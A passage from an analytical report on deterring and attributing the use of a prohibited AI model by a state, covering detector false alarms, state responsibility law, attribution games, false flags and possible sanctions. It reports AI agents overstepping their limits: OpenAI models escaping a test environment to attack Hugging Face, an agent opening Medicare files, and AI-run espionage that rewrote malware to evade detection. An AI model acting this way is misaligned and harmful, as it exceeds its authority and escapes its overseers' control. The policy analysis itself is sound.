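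The first part of this reply does little to rebut the objection. It may show that MAIM is no worse than an unregulated race, but it does not show that states would be able to observe AI projects well enough for sabotage to deter anyone. The argument about time depends on forecasts that could be wrong. Neither argument addresses Arnold's objection that counting chips and data centres may not reveal how close a project is to superintelligence.

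Some of Arnold's objections are weaker against a threat to punish use. Once other states have discovered a prohibited model, they know which government to watch and do not have to guess which of many projects is about to succeed. The number of chips also becomes a better guide, because it limits how many copies the possessor can run, however the model was developed. Late discovery is also less damaging, because a state can punish an attack a month later if the attack leaves it able to respond. Sabotage, in contrast, has to come before the model is finished, and Daley notes that finding a prohibited training run after someone has copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

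Open attacks are easier to observe than the development of a model. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists a clear red line among the things that make nuclear deterrence work. A cyberattack that blacked out a country would be nearly as clear as a nuclear explosion. Secret use of a model for advice or research is probably harder to observe than the original training run. Using the model to design a successor is a partial exception, because the possessor eventually has to train the successor. That may again occupy thousands of chips for months, unless the research has greatly reduced the computing power needed.

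### Why most alarms may be false

If violations are rare, most of an accurate detector's alarms can still be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors monitor 1,000 data centres and 20 of them break the rule. A detector that catches 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of lawful sites would flag 18 violators and 49 lawful sites.

| | Sites | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rule | 20 | 18 |
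| Lawful | 980 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 67 |

Of the 67 alarms, 18 (about 27 per cent) are real. If just two sites in 1,000 broke the rule, about 3.5 per cent of alarms would be real. An official told that the detector is "90 per cent accurate" might assume that an alarm means near-certain guilt, when the site is probably innocent.

A second test helps if its errors have different causes from those of the first. If it is equally accurate and fully independent, about 16 of the 18 violators fail it, along with two or three of the 49 lawful sites. Roughly 87 per cent of the sites that fail both tests are then violators. However, an unusual but lawful type of work could easily trigger false alarms in two sensors that both measure power. An employee's report would be a more useful second test because it would not depend on the same measurements.

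False alarms become a bigger problem when many chips are monitored. Kimpson's detector gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. Inspectors looking for a large training run could ignore alarms that did not occur on many chips at once, because such a run would trigger alarms on all its chips together. This would not work for finding a single copy of a prohibited model, which might need only sixteen chips.

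False alarms also weaken deterrence directly. If the possessor runs 20 lawful data centres and each has a 5 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. If the deterring states punished every alarm, that figure would be the chance of wrongful punishment in the earlier inequality.

People can sometimes catch a machine's mistake by asking whether its warning makes sense. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a false warning of an American nuclear attack in 1983 and decided it was an error, partly because the system showed only a handful of missiles and he expected a real attack to involve many more. An analyst who received an alarm about a prohibited model would find this kind of judgement harder, because a real violation might involve only a single copy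 running quietly.

The deterring states can reduce false alarms by making their alarm less sensitive, but it will then miss more violations. If it caught only 60 per cent of violations and flagged 0.5 per cent of lawful sites, about 71 per cent of alarms would be real, but eight of the 20 violators would go undetected instead of two. The better setting depends on how the states plan to respond to an alarm. A sensitive alarm makes sense if they would next ask to inspect the site, but they should want much stronger evidence before cutting off the possessor's chip supply.

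## Whether use can be attributed to a state

If a power grid fails and engineers find that an AI system broke into its controls, other states still have to work out whom to punish. Attribution means establishing which model carried out the attack, who ran the model and who ordered the attack. Each of these needs different evidence, and investigators may establish one while knowing little about the others.

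| Question | Evidence | Who is most likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Was an AI model involved? | Speed, number of attempts, typical errors | The victim |
| Which model? | Logs of requests and outputs, or an ability that no other model has | Whoever runs the model |
| Who ran it? | Accounts, payments, servers, reused code | Internet companies and intelligence agencies |
| Who ordered it? | Written orders, intercepted messages, witnesses | The government responsible |

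Victims can often tell that an AI model was involved. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. An attacker that fails thousands of times in a few days and keeps finding new routes is probably automated. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know who was responsible.

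Identifying the model is harder. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI later said that two of its models had taken part and that the main one was an internal research model that only a few employees used. Hugging Face had never seen that model, so it could not have recognised it by its behaviour. A prohibited model would probably be just as unfamiliar to its victims.

Investigators used to narrow the list of suspects by skill, because only states and a few criminal groups could run a complex campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that skill is no longer a reliable clue, since individuals with AI can now do work that recently required many specialists. Access records can mislead too. In one case, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so tracing the attacks through the key would have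 led first to that company.

Automation also leaves fewer human traces, because it involves fewer people who might make a revealing mistake or talk to a foreign intelligence service. In an espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people did an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

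### What the law requires

International law can attribute the use of a prohibited model to a state without proof that a leader ordered it. The usual starting point is the Articles on State Responsibility, which a United Nations commission of lawyers completed in 2001. Article 4 treats the conduct of a state organ, such as an army or intelligence service, as the conduct of the state. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, point out that this holds whether a person or a machine carried out the act. A state is therefore responsible if its military cyber unit ran the model.

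Article 8, which covers private groups acting under a state's direction or control, is more demanding. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the contra rebels in Nicaragua, even though it had financed, organised and equipped them and even selected their targets. The court found that the United States lacked "effective control" of the operations in question. A state with a prohibited model could exploit this by letting a friendly company or militia run it.

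Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, set out a framework that divides attribution into three levels:

- **Technical:** forensic evidence shows that a system under the state's control carried out the operation. Several independent clues have to agree, because an attack that merely comes from government computers may have another author.
- **Operational:** a record identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system.
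- **Command:** the commander who authorised it knew, or should have known, what kind of acts it would carry out, and failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful use.

Malik and colleagues apply these levels to three cases: Stuxnet; NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries; and Volt Typhoon, a series of intrusions into American infrastructure that the United States blames on China.

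| Case | Technical | Operational | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Strong | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| NotPetya | Resolved | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Volt Typhoon | Weak | Undocumented | Cannot be resolved |

Public evidence supports attribution no further than the technical level in any of the three cases. The missing records would normally be in the attacker's classified files, so states that waited for them would hardly ever carry out a threat. Attribution at the command level is especially hard with AI. Malik and colleagues cite an appeal ruling of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that a commander is not liable merely for knowing of some risk, however low. The International Criminal Court has a broader standard, but a model that works at machine speed may do the damage before its commander receives any warning.

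Evidence that a state organ ran the model would, however, be enough to attribute its use to the state under Article 4. The deterring states could leave the question of who gave the order until they decided whether to punish individuals. Britain and the United States also maintain that the law does not oblige them to publish their evidence, though allies would probably want to see some before joining a response that would hurt them too.

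### How long attribution has taken

| Incident | Act | Discovery | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | June 2017 | The same day | Governments blamed Russia in February 2018, and an American indictment named six officers in October 2020 |
| GTG-1002 (espionage using Claude) | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group on 13 November 2025 |
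| Australian Medicare files | 18 June 2026 | August 2026 | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September 2026 |
| Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July 2026 | Disclosed on 16 July | OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and said so the next day |
| GTG-20006 (espionage using Claude) | Between December 2025 and August 2026 | Date not published | Anthropic linked it to Russia on 10 September 2026 |

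GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, which targeted about 30 organisations. The hackers used Anthropic's service, so the company could read their requests, measure how fast they arrived and follow the accounts. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and published its findings about two months after detecting it. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic had "high confidence" in the group's link to China. The company's report describes the hacking in detail but does not give the evidence for that link, so other governments would have to trust Anthropic or find their own evidence.

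Anthropic gave more reasons for linking GTG-20006 to Russia. One operator spoke Russian, the targets were concentrated in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and the methods resembled those of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments connect to Russian foreign intelligence. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) still calls the campaign "suspected Russia-linked". The clues support one another, but a patient impostor could fake most of them.

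In the Hugging Face case, even the operator of the models did not immediately recognise its own attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk by OpenAI. On 19 July OpenAI was investigating an intrusion into its own systems, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials that had turned up. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because its attacker had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the two incidents were the same.

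The account kept changing after that. OpenAI and Hugging Face at first gave different accounts of how the agents got in. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face corrected its statement about the role of third parties on 30 July. Four weeks later, an outside review found that roughly 700 agents had attacked, not the one or two previously assumed (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). A government that retaliated in the first week would have known very little about the attack.

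That review also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and that OpenAI redacted parts of their report. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, says the redactions did not affect its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

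The Medicare case took much longer to come to light than the Hugging Face one. An OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI told the government 84 days later. A hostile actor with the model would have had no reason to tell the government.

### When the operator shares nothing

In each of these AI cases, the company that ran the model supplied the decisive information. If a possessor runs a prohibited model on its own chips, no foreign company has the logs. Companies that run lawful services also miss some misuse. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that capable attackers may avoid Anthropic by using open models or other providers.

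Investigators would then have to rely on the methods they used for NotPetya. Malik and colleagues list some of the evidence in the 2020 indictment. The program reused parts of earlier attacks by Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit, and some of the infrastructure overlapped with a 2016 intrusion at the World Anti-Doping Agency. The American government was confident enough to charge six named officers without help from Russia. So attribution is possible without the operator's logs, but governments took nearly eight months to blame Russia, and no one was charged for more than three years.

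That evidence existed partly because hackers reuse tools to save effort, and AI makes reuse less necessary. GTG-20006 used agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rewrite the malware until the products no longer did. The possessor of a prohibited model could have it write new tools for every operation. The possessor would still need servers and targets, and its choice of both might identify it, but investigators would have less code to compare.

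The rarity of a prohibited model could help investigators attribute its use to a state. If an attack was clearly beyond the capabilities of any lawful model, and only one state was known to have a model that could carry it out, there would be few other suspects.

The possessor could still be punished after a delay of eight months, but it could spend those months using the model to build a stronger successor or to protect itself against the expected response. A slow investigation would therefore work better against a single attack than against a continuing research programme.

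### Traces in nuclear material

Nuclear attacks are easier to attribute than some attacks that use AI. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that a nuclear attacker could not expect to go unidentified, because satellites detect missile launches and scientists can analyse the nuclear material. It raises the concern that AI will make confident attribution impossible for some other attacks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons that take effect long after release. AI could also spread false stories about who was responsible.

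Nuclear forensics works because the way a state makes its material leaves physical traces. The mixture of plutonium isotopes depends on the reactor and on how long the fuel stayed inside, and chemical processing leaves characteristic impurities. Scientists can even estimate when someone last purified the plutonium. Plutonium-241 turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years, and purification removes the americium that has already formed. If a sample contains *R* atoms of americium-241 for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, its approximate age in years is

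*t* = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + *R*)

If *R* is 0.1, someone purified the plutonium about two years ago. Investigators can compare the age, isotopes and impurities with what they know about each country's reactors and plants. If they have no sample from a suspected country, they may only be able to rule out other countries.

Model weights have no comparable history. A perfect copy is identical to the original, no matter who made it or when. A developer could hide a slightly different pattern in each copy so that investigators could trace a leaked file to its source, but a state that trained a prohibited model in secret would have little reason to add such patterns. The victim of a cyberattack also sees only what the model did, such as its login attempts, not its weights.

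### Deterrence when the defender may blame the wrong state

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, use a mathematical game to examine what uncertain attribution does to deterrence. It has several possible attackers and one defender, and proceeds in three steps:

1. Chance gives at most one attacker an opportunity. That attacker would gain *x* from attacking, and would lose 1 if the defender retaliated against it.
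2. The defender receives a signal, which stands for everything it knows about a possible attack, such as the targets, the servers and the style of the code. The signal may point to the wrong attacker or to an attack that never happened. An attack may also leave the defender with no sign that anything is wrong.
3. The defender estimates the probability *β* that each attacker is guilty and decides whether to retaliate. Hitting a guilty attacker is worth *y* to the defender, while hitting an innocent one is worth *y* − 1, which is a loss.

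The defender therefore retaliates against an attacker when

*y* − (1 − *β*) > 0, or *β* > 1 − *y*

If *y* is 0.25, it has to be more than 75 per cent sure. An attacker attacks if *x* is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its risk of retaliation. The earlier inequality for a threat against use includes the same added probability.

If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every signal and suspects the others less. The others then face less risk, so they also attack more often. States that focus on a known possessor of a prohibited model might therefore encourage attacks by everyone else.

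Baliga and colleagues give real examples of each kind of mistake. In 1998 the American government blamed Iraq for break-ins at military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate, but the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Iran failed to detect Stuxnet for more than a year because its engineers blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. In 2018 the Democratic Party reported an apparent Russian attack on its voter database, but the activity was a test arranged by the party's Michigan branch.

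Better information does not always reduce these attacks.

| Change in the defender's information | Effect on attacks | Possible example for a prohibited model |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Fewer attacks | A register of security tests that use AI |
| New detections that identify the right attacker | Fewer attacks | An informant in the possessor's cyber unit |
| Better detection of all attacks, with equally good identification | Fewer attacks | More complete intrusion logs everywhere |
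| Missing attacks that would otherwise confuse identification | Fewer attacks | Filtering out amateur intrusions that resemble the possessor's |
| New detections that are hard to attribute | Sometimes more attacks | A sensor that recognises AI intrusions but not whose model made them |
| More certainty about attacks that already bring retaliation | Sometimes more attacks | A hidden marker that appears in some of the model's work |

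The paper uses an invented example to show how better detection can backfire. Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia each have a one-in-three chance of getting an opportunity to attack. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of each country's attacks. The Israeli attacks it detects always produce signal A, while the Saudi ones produce A or B equally often. Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia 50 per cent. After signal A, Iran is 76 per cent sure that Israel attacked, and after B it is certain that Saudi Arabia did, so it retaliates in both cases.

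Suppose Iran now learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these produce signal B. The probability that B came from a Saudi attack falls to 38 per cent, so Iran stops retaliating after B. Saudi Arabia no longer risks retaliation and attacks at every opportunity. More of the attacks that produce signal A are then Saudi, and the probability that A came from an Israeli one falls to 62 per cent. Iran therefore stops retaliating altogether, and both countries attack whenever they can, even though Iran detects more attacks than before.

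Greater certainty can also backfire. Suppose the United States finds a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but can detect it in only some North Korean attacks. If American officials do not find the code after an apparent attack, they are more inclined to think it was a false alarm. In the paper's numerical example, North Korea then attacks in 33 per cent of cases instead of 25 per cent. The same could happen if deterring states learned to recognise a hidden marker in the outputs of a prohibited model. Baliga and colleagues assume that attackers know how well the defender can identify them, and note that improvements the attackers do not know about can only help the defender. The deterring states would therefore be wise to keep such a discovery secret.

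They might also commit in advance to a response for each kind of evidence. In the game, such a commitment always reduces attacks, though the defender may do better to retaliate less often when the evidence is especially ambiguous. The defender should also concentrate on the attackers that are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. A cautious government considering whether to copy a model might therefore be a better target for the threat than a possessor determined to use it whatever the consequences.

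The game assumes that the defender wants to retaliate once it knows who attacked, which is often doubtful. It also assumes that everyone knows how likely each signal is, although nobody would have enough experience with a prohibited model to know this. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) adds messages from the defender about its ability to retaliate, and finds that the defender can sometimes benefit from sending unclear ones.

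### False flags

A false-flag operation is an attack disguised as another party's work. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. North Korea was a convenient scapegoat because it already had a reputation for such attacks. In the game, attackers are more likely to imitate a state that is aggressive, easy to detect, easy to identify or easy to copy.

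The known possessor of a prohibited model would be easy to frame for another state's attack. Other governments already distrust it and expect it to launch fast, automated attacks. A third state could run a lawful model at high speed and leave some clues in the possessor's language, leading the deterring states to blame the possessor.

The possessor could exploit this by attacking and then claiming someone had framed it. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* describes this difficulty in the Titan Rain intrusions into American computers. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but the hackers could have been Chinese civilians acting alone or another country that had manipulated its digital footprints.

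Investigators can give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake. Anyone can route an attack through a foreign address or insert a few words of Russian, but fabricating a human source, years of payments or a large data centre that was busy at the right time is much harder. An innocent possessor could also open its logs to inspectors, though this would reveal what else it had done with the model.

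### Stolen copies

If investigators prove beyond doubt that a particular prohibited model carried out an attack, and only one state has the weights, they have identified the attacker. If a criminal group has stolen a copy and is just as likely to attack, the probability that the state is guilty is only 50 per cent. The deterring states could be more than 75 per cent sure of the state's guilt only if they believed it was more than three times as likely to have attacked as all the other holders combined.

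A state that has a prohibited model could attack more safely if a copy were stolen, or falsely reported stolen, because others would also be suspected. It might even leak a copy deliberately for this reason. The scale of an attack can provide some evidence of who was responsible, since a criminal group with sixteen chips could not run thousands of copies at once. But either the state or a criminal group could have carried out a small operation, such as stealing one ministry's files.

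The deterring states could hold the possessor responsible for every copy until it reports a theft and helps to trace the thieves. This would give it a strong reason to protect the weights and to admit a loss quickly. However, it could falsely report a theft shortly before attacking, so a report alone should not end its responsibility. The other states would need evidence that the theft had happened.

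### Agents that act without orders

Even if investigators know which state ran the model, they may not know whether anyone ordered it to attack. The chief executive of Hugging Face said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. He could believe this partly because OpenAI had admitted responsibility and was helping to investigate. A government whose power grid was attacked by a rival's model would have much less reason to believe the rival's claim that it was an accident.

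Another of the Articles on State Responsibility makes a state responsible for what its officials do in their official role, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. No court has established how far this reasoning applies to software. It would be odd, though, if a state that is responsible for a soldier who disobeys orders were not responsible when a program its army chose to run departs from its instructions.

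Treaty language drafted by Nayak and colleagues would make a state that authorises an autonomous cyber system responsible for harm from the system's actions "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation", even if no human chose the target. The state could avoid responsibility only by showing that it had kept enough control over the system and that the harmful action was outside the system's programmed limits.

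The study measures control with a score from 0 to 1. Being able to stop the system counts for 30 per cent, understanding it and predicting its actions for 25 per cent each, and having time to intervene and being able to audit it for 10 per cent each. These weights are illustrative and not derived from data. An attack on a wholly civilian target such as a hospital would require a score of 0.98. The study's hypothetical well-governed system scores 0.91, so no state in the study could use the exception after such an attack.

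The draft is strict, but it may not cover an agent that escapes. OpenAI's models were supposed to stay in a closed test environment, so nobody had authorised their attack on Hugging Face. If a government had run them, it could argue that the basic rule did not apply and so it did not need the exception. The draft also covers only systems that a state authorises to choose and attack targets, which would exclude a research model that started hacking unexpectedly. A threat meant to deter the use of a prohibited model would have to cover both cases.

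### Making the possessor liable for everything the model does

One reply to these difficulties is that a state should answer for anything its prohibited model does, whether or not anyone ordered it. Under this rule, which lawyers call strict liability, the victim does not have to prove intention or carelessness. One precedent is the Space Liability Convention of 1972, which makes a state that launches an object into space absolutely liable for damage the object does on the ground. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million.

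Strict liability suits prohibited models in some ways. The possessor chose to break the agreement or acquire a stolen model, and is best placed to contain the model. Like judging use by its effects, strict liability removes the excuse that an attack was an accident. Investigators would also no longer need evidence of who gave the order, which is the hardest evidence to get.

But they would still have to show whose model it was. Canada could show whose satellite had come down because satellites are few, governments track them, and the Soviet Union knew that its own had fallen. An AI attack may leave no comparable debris. Strict liability therefore helps most when investigators have already traced an attack to the possessor's computers and the dispute is about what the possessor's leaders intended.

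Strict liability also punishes the possessor for some attacks it could not prevent. The earlier inequality shows when this becomes self-defeating. In its first example, with a 0.6 chance of attribution and a 0.05 chance of punishment despite restraint, the punishment had to be about 3.1 times the possessor's gain. Suppose strict liability raises the chance of attribution to 0.9, because nobody has to prove that the possessor ordered the attack, but also makes the possessor more likely to be punished for thefts, false flags and accidents.

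| Chance of punishment despite restraint | Punishment needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.1 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 0.37 | 3.1 |
| 0.50 | 4.0 |

In this example, strict liability strengthens deterrence if a possessor that refrains has less than about a 37 per cent chance of being punished anyway. Above that, it gains too little by refraining. The figures are invented, but they suggest applying strict liability to accidents with copies the possessor controls, and being more careful about applying it to stolen copies and possible false flags.

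A softer rule would presume that the possessor was responsible and let it prove otherwise. If the evidence pointed to its model, the possessor would have to open its logs, show where its copies had been running and let inspectors check a sample. This would put the burden on the party with the best information and give an innocent possessor a reason to keep good records. However, a guilty possessor could falsify its records, and an innocent one might refuse inspection for fear of espionage. The deterring states could reasonably demand compensation based on this presumption, but they should require direct evidence of a deliberate attack before retaliating with force.

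## Which responses could be threatened, and whether threats and promises would be believed

If investigators trace an attack or a secret research programme to the possessor, the deterring states have to respond, and they need to choose the response before making the threat. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, expects specific military uses of AI to be easier to deter than its development, because states cannot clearly describe a system that nobody has built. She compares this with cyberattacks, where great powers have struggled to deter hacking in general but have done better with particular attacks. This suggests matching responses to uses, and the available responses differ greatly in speed and cost.

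### What the deterring states could do

Sanctions are the usual first step. Governments can freeze a possessor's foreign assets, shut its banks out of international payments or stop buying its exports. In February 2022, within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia kept fighting, partly because it could still sell oil to China and India. Financial sanctions are mainly available to the United States and its allies, since so much world trade depends on the dollar. If the United States were the possessor, other states would have far fewer ways to hurt it.

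Cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, could cut off a country within hours, and three American firms have more than half of the world market. But a state is unlikely to run a secret model on a foreign company's computers, so this would mostly hurt its ordinary businesses. Stopping chip sales affects the model more directly but takes longer, because the state keeps the chips it already has. If a tenth of them failed each year (an invented figure), 59 per cent would still work after five years. A chip cut-off would therefore work better against a research programme that needs to grow than against a single attack. Both measures depend on private companies, which, as Lonergan points out, may not share their government's interests.

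The deterring states could also use chips as a reward. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, named after Atoms for Peace. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and jointly deny essential inputs to countries that stayed out. They could gradually readmit a state that had a prohibited model but didn't use it.

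An attack on the data centres that run the model would interrupt its use as well as punish it. Hackers who had already broken into a site could shut down its power or cooling, and missiles could destroy the chips. The possessor could resume elsewhere with another copy, but a delay of a few days might matter if the model were attacking a power grid. A cyberattack would also reveal how the hackers got in, so the same method might not work twice. Bombing is much more dangerous because the possessor might retaliate. Syria did not retaliate after Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, but Syria had no nuclear weapons.

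The deterring states could instead threaten to stop obeying the training ban, much as some members of the Geneva Protocol reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first. The United States did something similar in August 2019, when it left a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles after accusing Russia of deploying one, but Russia kept the missile. A possessor would probably believe a threat to abandon the training ban, because its rivals would want comparable models anyway. But training takes months, and thieves could steal each additional model or its owner could lose control of it. The deterring states could limit the danger by building a single model under joint control, for defence only, though they would then have to trust one another with it.

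Finally, states could promise to defend one another, so that a possessor that attacked one small country would also face its allies. NATO said in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its mutual defence clause, Article 5. In July 2022 a cyberattack disabled many of the Albanian government's online services. Albania, a NATO member, blamed Iran and considered invoking the clause, but only broke off diplomatic relations. Allies are more likely to keep a promise of practical help, such as engineers, spare equipment and software repairs, than a promise to go to war over a computer failure.

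| Response | Speed | Reversibility | Cost to the sender | Risk of escalation | Use it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial and trade sanctions | Days to impose, months or years to hurt | High | Lost trade, higher prices | Low to moderate | Continuing secret use, theft of secrets |
| Cutting off cloud services | Hours to days | High | Lost customers | Low | Commercial release |
| Cutting off chips | Months to years | High, but the possessor may learn to make its own | Lost sales | Low to moderate | Large-scale research, training a successor |
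| Cyberattack on data centres | Hours if hackers already have access | Partial | Loses a secret way in | Moderate | An attack in progress |
| Military attack on data centres | Hours to days | None | Possibly war | Very high | An imminent or continuing catastrophe |
| Release from the training ban | Months | Very low once new models exist | Weakens the ban for everyone | Moderate, through a new race | Use that is quickly shifting the balance of power |
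| Collective defence | Immediate pledge, help within days | High for aid, low for war | Members may join a distant conflict | Low for aid, high for war | Attacks on other states |

These ratings are rough, since nobody has yet used most of these responses against an AI project. But the most reversible responses mostly take a long time to hurt their target, and the ones that can stop a use within hours are the most dangerous. This makes it hard to find a suitable response to a fast but moderately harmful use, such as a week-long campaign of theft from foreign banks. A cyberattack on the servers involved may be the best option, if the deterring states have prepared one.

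### Which threats a possessor would believe

Making a threat more severe can make it less credible. According to War on the Rocks, a nuclear threat against a state that could retaliate with its own nuclear weapons lacks credibility because carrying it out would be irrational. The taboo against nuclear use weakens such threats further. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The United States could not credibly threaten Russia with a nuclear strike over the invasion because it did not have enough at stake to risk one in return. By the same logic, a nuclear threat might deter a possessor of a prohibited model from crippling the United States, but not from using the model to help an ally win a war elsewhere.

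A state can make an irrational threat believable by letting a machine carry it out. War on the Rocks points out that a computer does not weigh the consequences of retaliation unless someone programs it to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching missiles if the leadership was dead, and warns that automated launch may appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The paper objects that such systems may miss things humans would grasp intuitively, and that adversaries can manipulate them. Lonergan adds that automation can undermine reassurance. If a state cannot stop its own punishment, the target has less reason to believe that compliance will protect it.

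Automatic sanctions have the same advantage with less danger. Patell and Guest describe how the United Nations arranged this for Iran in 2015. If a participant in the nuclear agreement reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but here it could veto only the attempt to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions were back a month later. A coalition could use the same method to suspend chip deliveries to a possessor, so that no single member could protect it. Patell and Guest note that a false accusation could also trigger the punishment, but that if someone had the power to stop it, a powerful violator could put pressure on them.

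### The power shift problem

A government that intends to carry out its threat may lose the ability to do so. If the possessor uses its model to strengthen its economy and armed forces, a penalty that would have been severe in January may be bearable by December. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They discuss it as a problem for promises, but it affects threats in the same way. Political scientists have long known that a coming shift in power can cause a war even when neither side is mistaken about the other, because the declining state does better by fighting now than by relying on promises its rival will later have no reason to keep.

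The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deterring states could inflict at most 100 units of harm on the possessor the day it first uses the model, and that this maximum halves every four months. If they need eight months to establish who was responsible, about as long as governments took to blame Russia for NotPetya, they can inflict only 25 units. In the earlier example, using the model raised the probability of punishment by 0.32, so the threat would deter uses worth up to 8 units to the possessor instead of 32. If the maximum halves only every two years, the states can still inflict 79 units after eight months and deter uses worth up to 25.

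Some responses would weaken sooner than others. Trade sanctions would lose their force early, because a possessor whose factories and laboratories run largely on AI might need little from abroad. Cutting off the possessor's chip supply would matter less once the model had helped it design and make its own chips. Nuclear weapons hidden in submarines would probably keep their force longest, but states cannot credibly threaten to use them in response to most things the possessor might do.

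The deterring states could partly solve this by freezing assets and suspending chip deliveries as soon as they had good reason for suspicion, then making the measures permanent or lifting them when the investigation ended. A mistake would still hurt an innocent possessor, but less than a mistaken airstrike would. They could also take some form of collateral in advance, while the possessor still needed something from them.

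### Whether AI would give decisive superiority

The power shift is most dangerous if the model could protect its possessor from nuclear retaliation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that it could. Supporters of this view expect powerful AI to produce new weapons, including cyberweapons that could disable a rival's means of retaliation. One supporter, Leopold Aschenbrenner, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI progress accelerates sharply.

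Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, offers a more specific argument based on costs. To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker has to do six things:

- stop it from launching when it detects the attack;
- destroy its submarines;
- destroy its mobile launchers;
- destroy its missile silos;
- intercept any missiles that survive;
- overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

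Pimpale thinks the obstacle to these tasks has been cost, not physics. An interceptor might cost $10 million and the missile it stops $1 million, so the defender can always add missiles more cheaply than the attacker can stop them. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. An attacker with a large lead in AI could then afford radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which he thinks might reduce first-strike deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Leaders might then be more willing to consider a first strike.

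Pimpale's figures do not quite support his conclusion. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, research takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI made both free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require production costs to drop by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale argues that components can become much cheaper too, citing a satellite instrument that sells for over $100,000 but contains parts worth perhaps a few thousand. But a tenfold fall would only bring his $10 million interceptor down to the price of the missile, and the $100,000 interceptor in his example would require a hundredfold fall. A rich state could still win at equal prices by outspending its rival, but that would take longer and be easier to notice.

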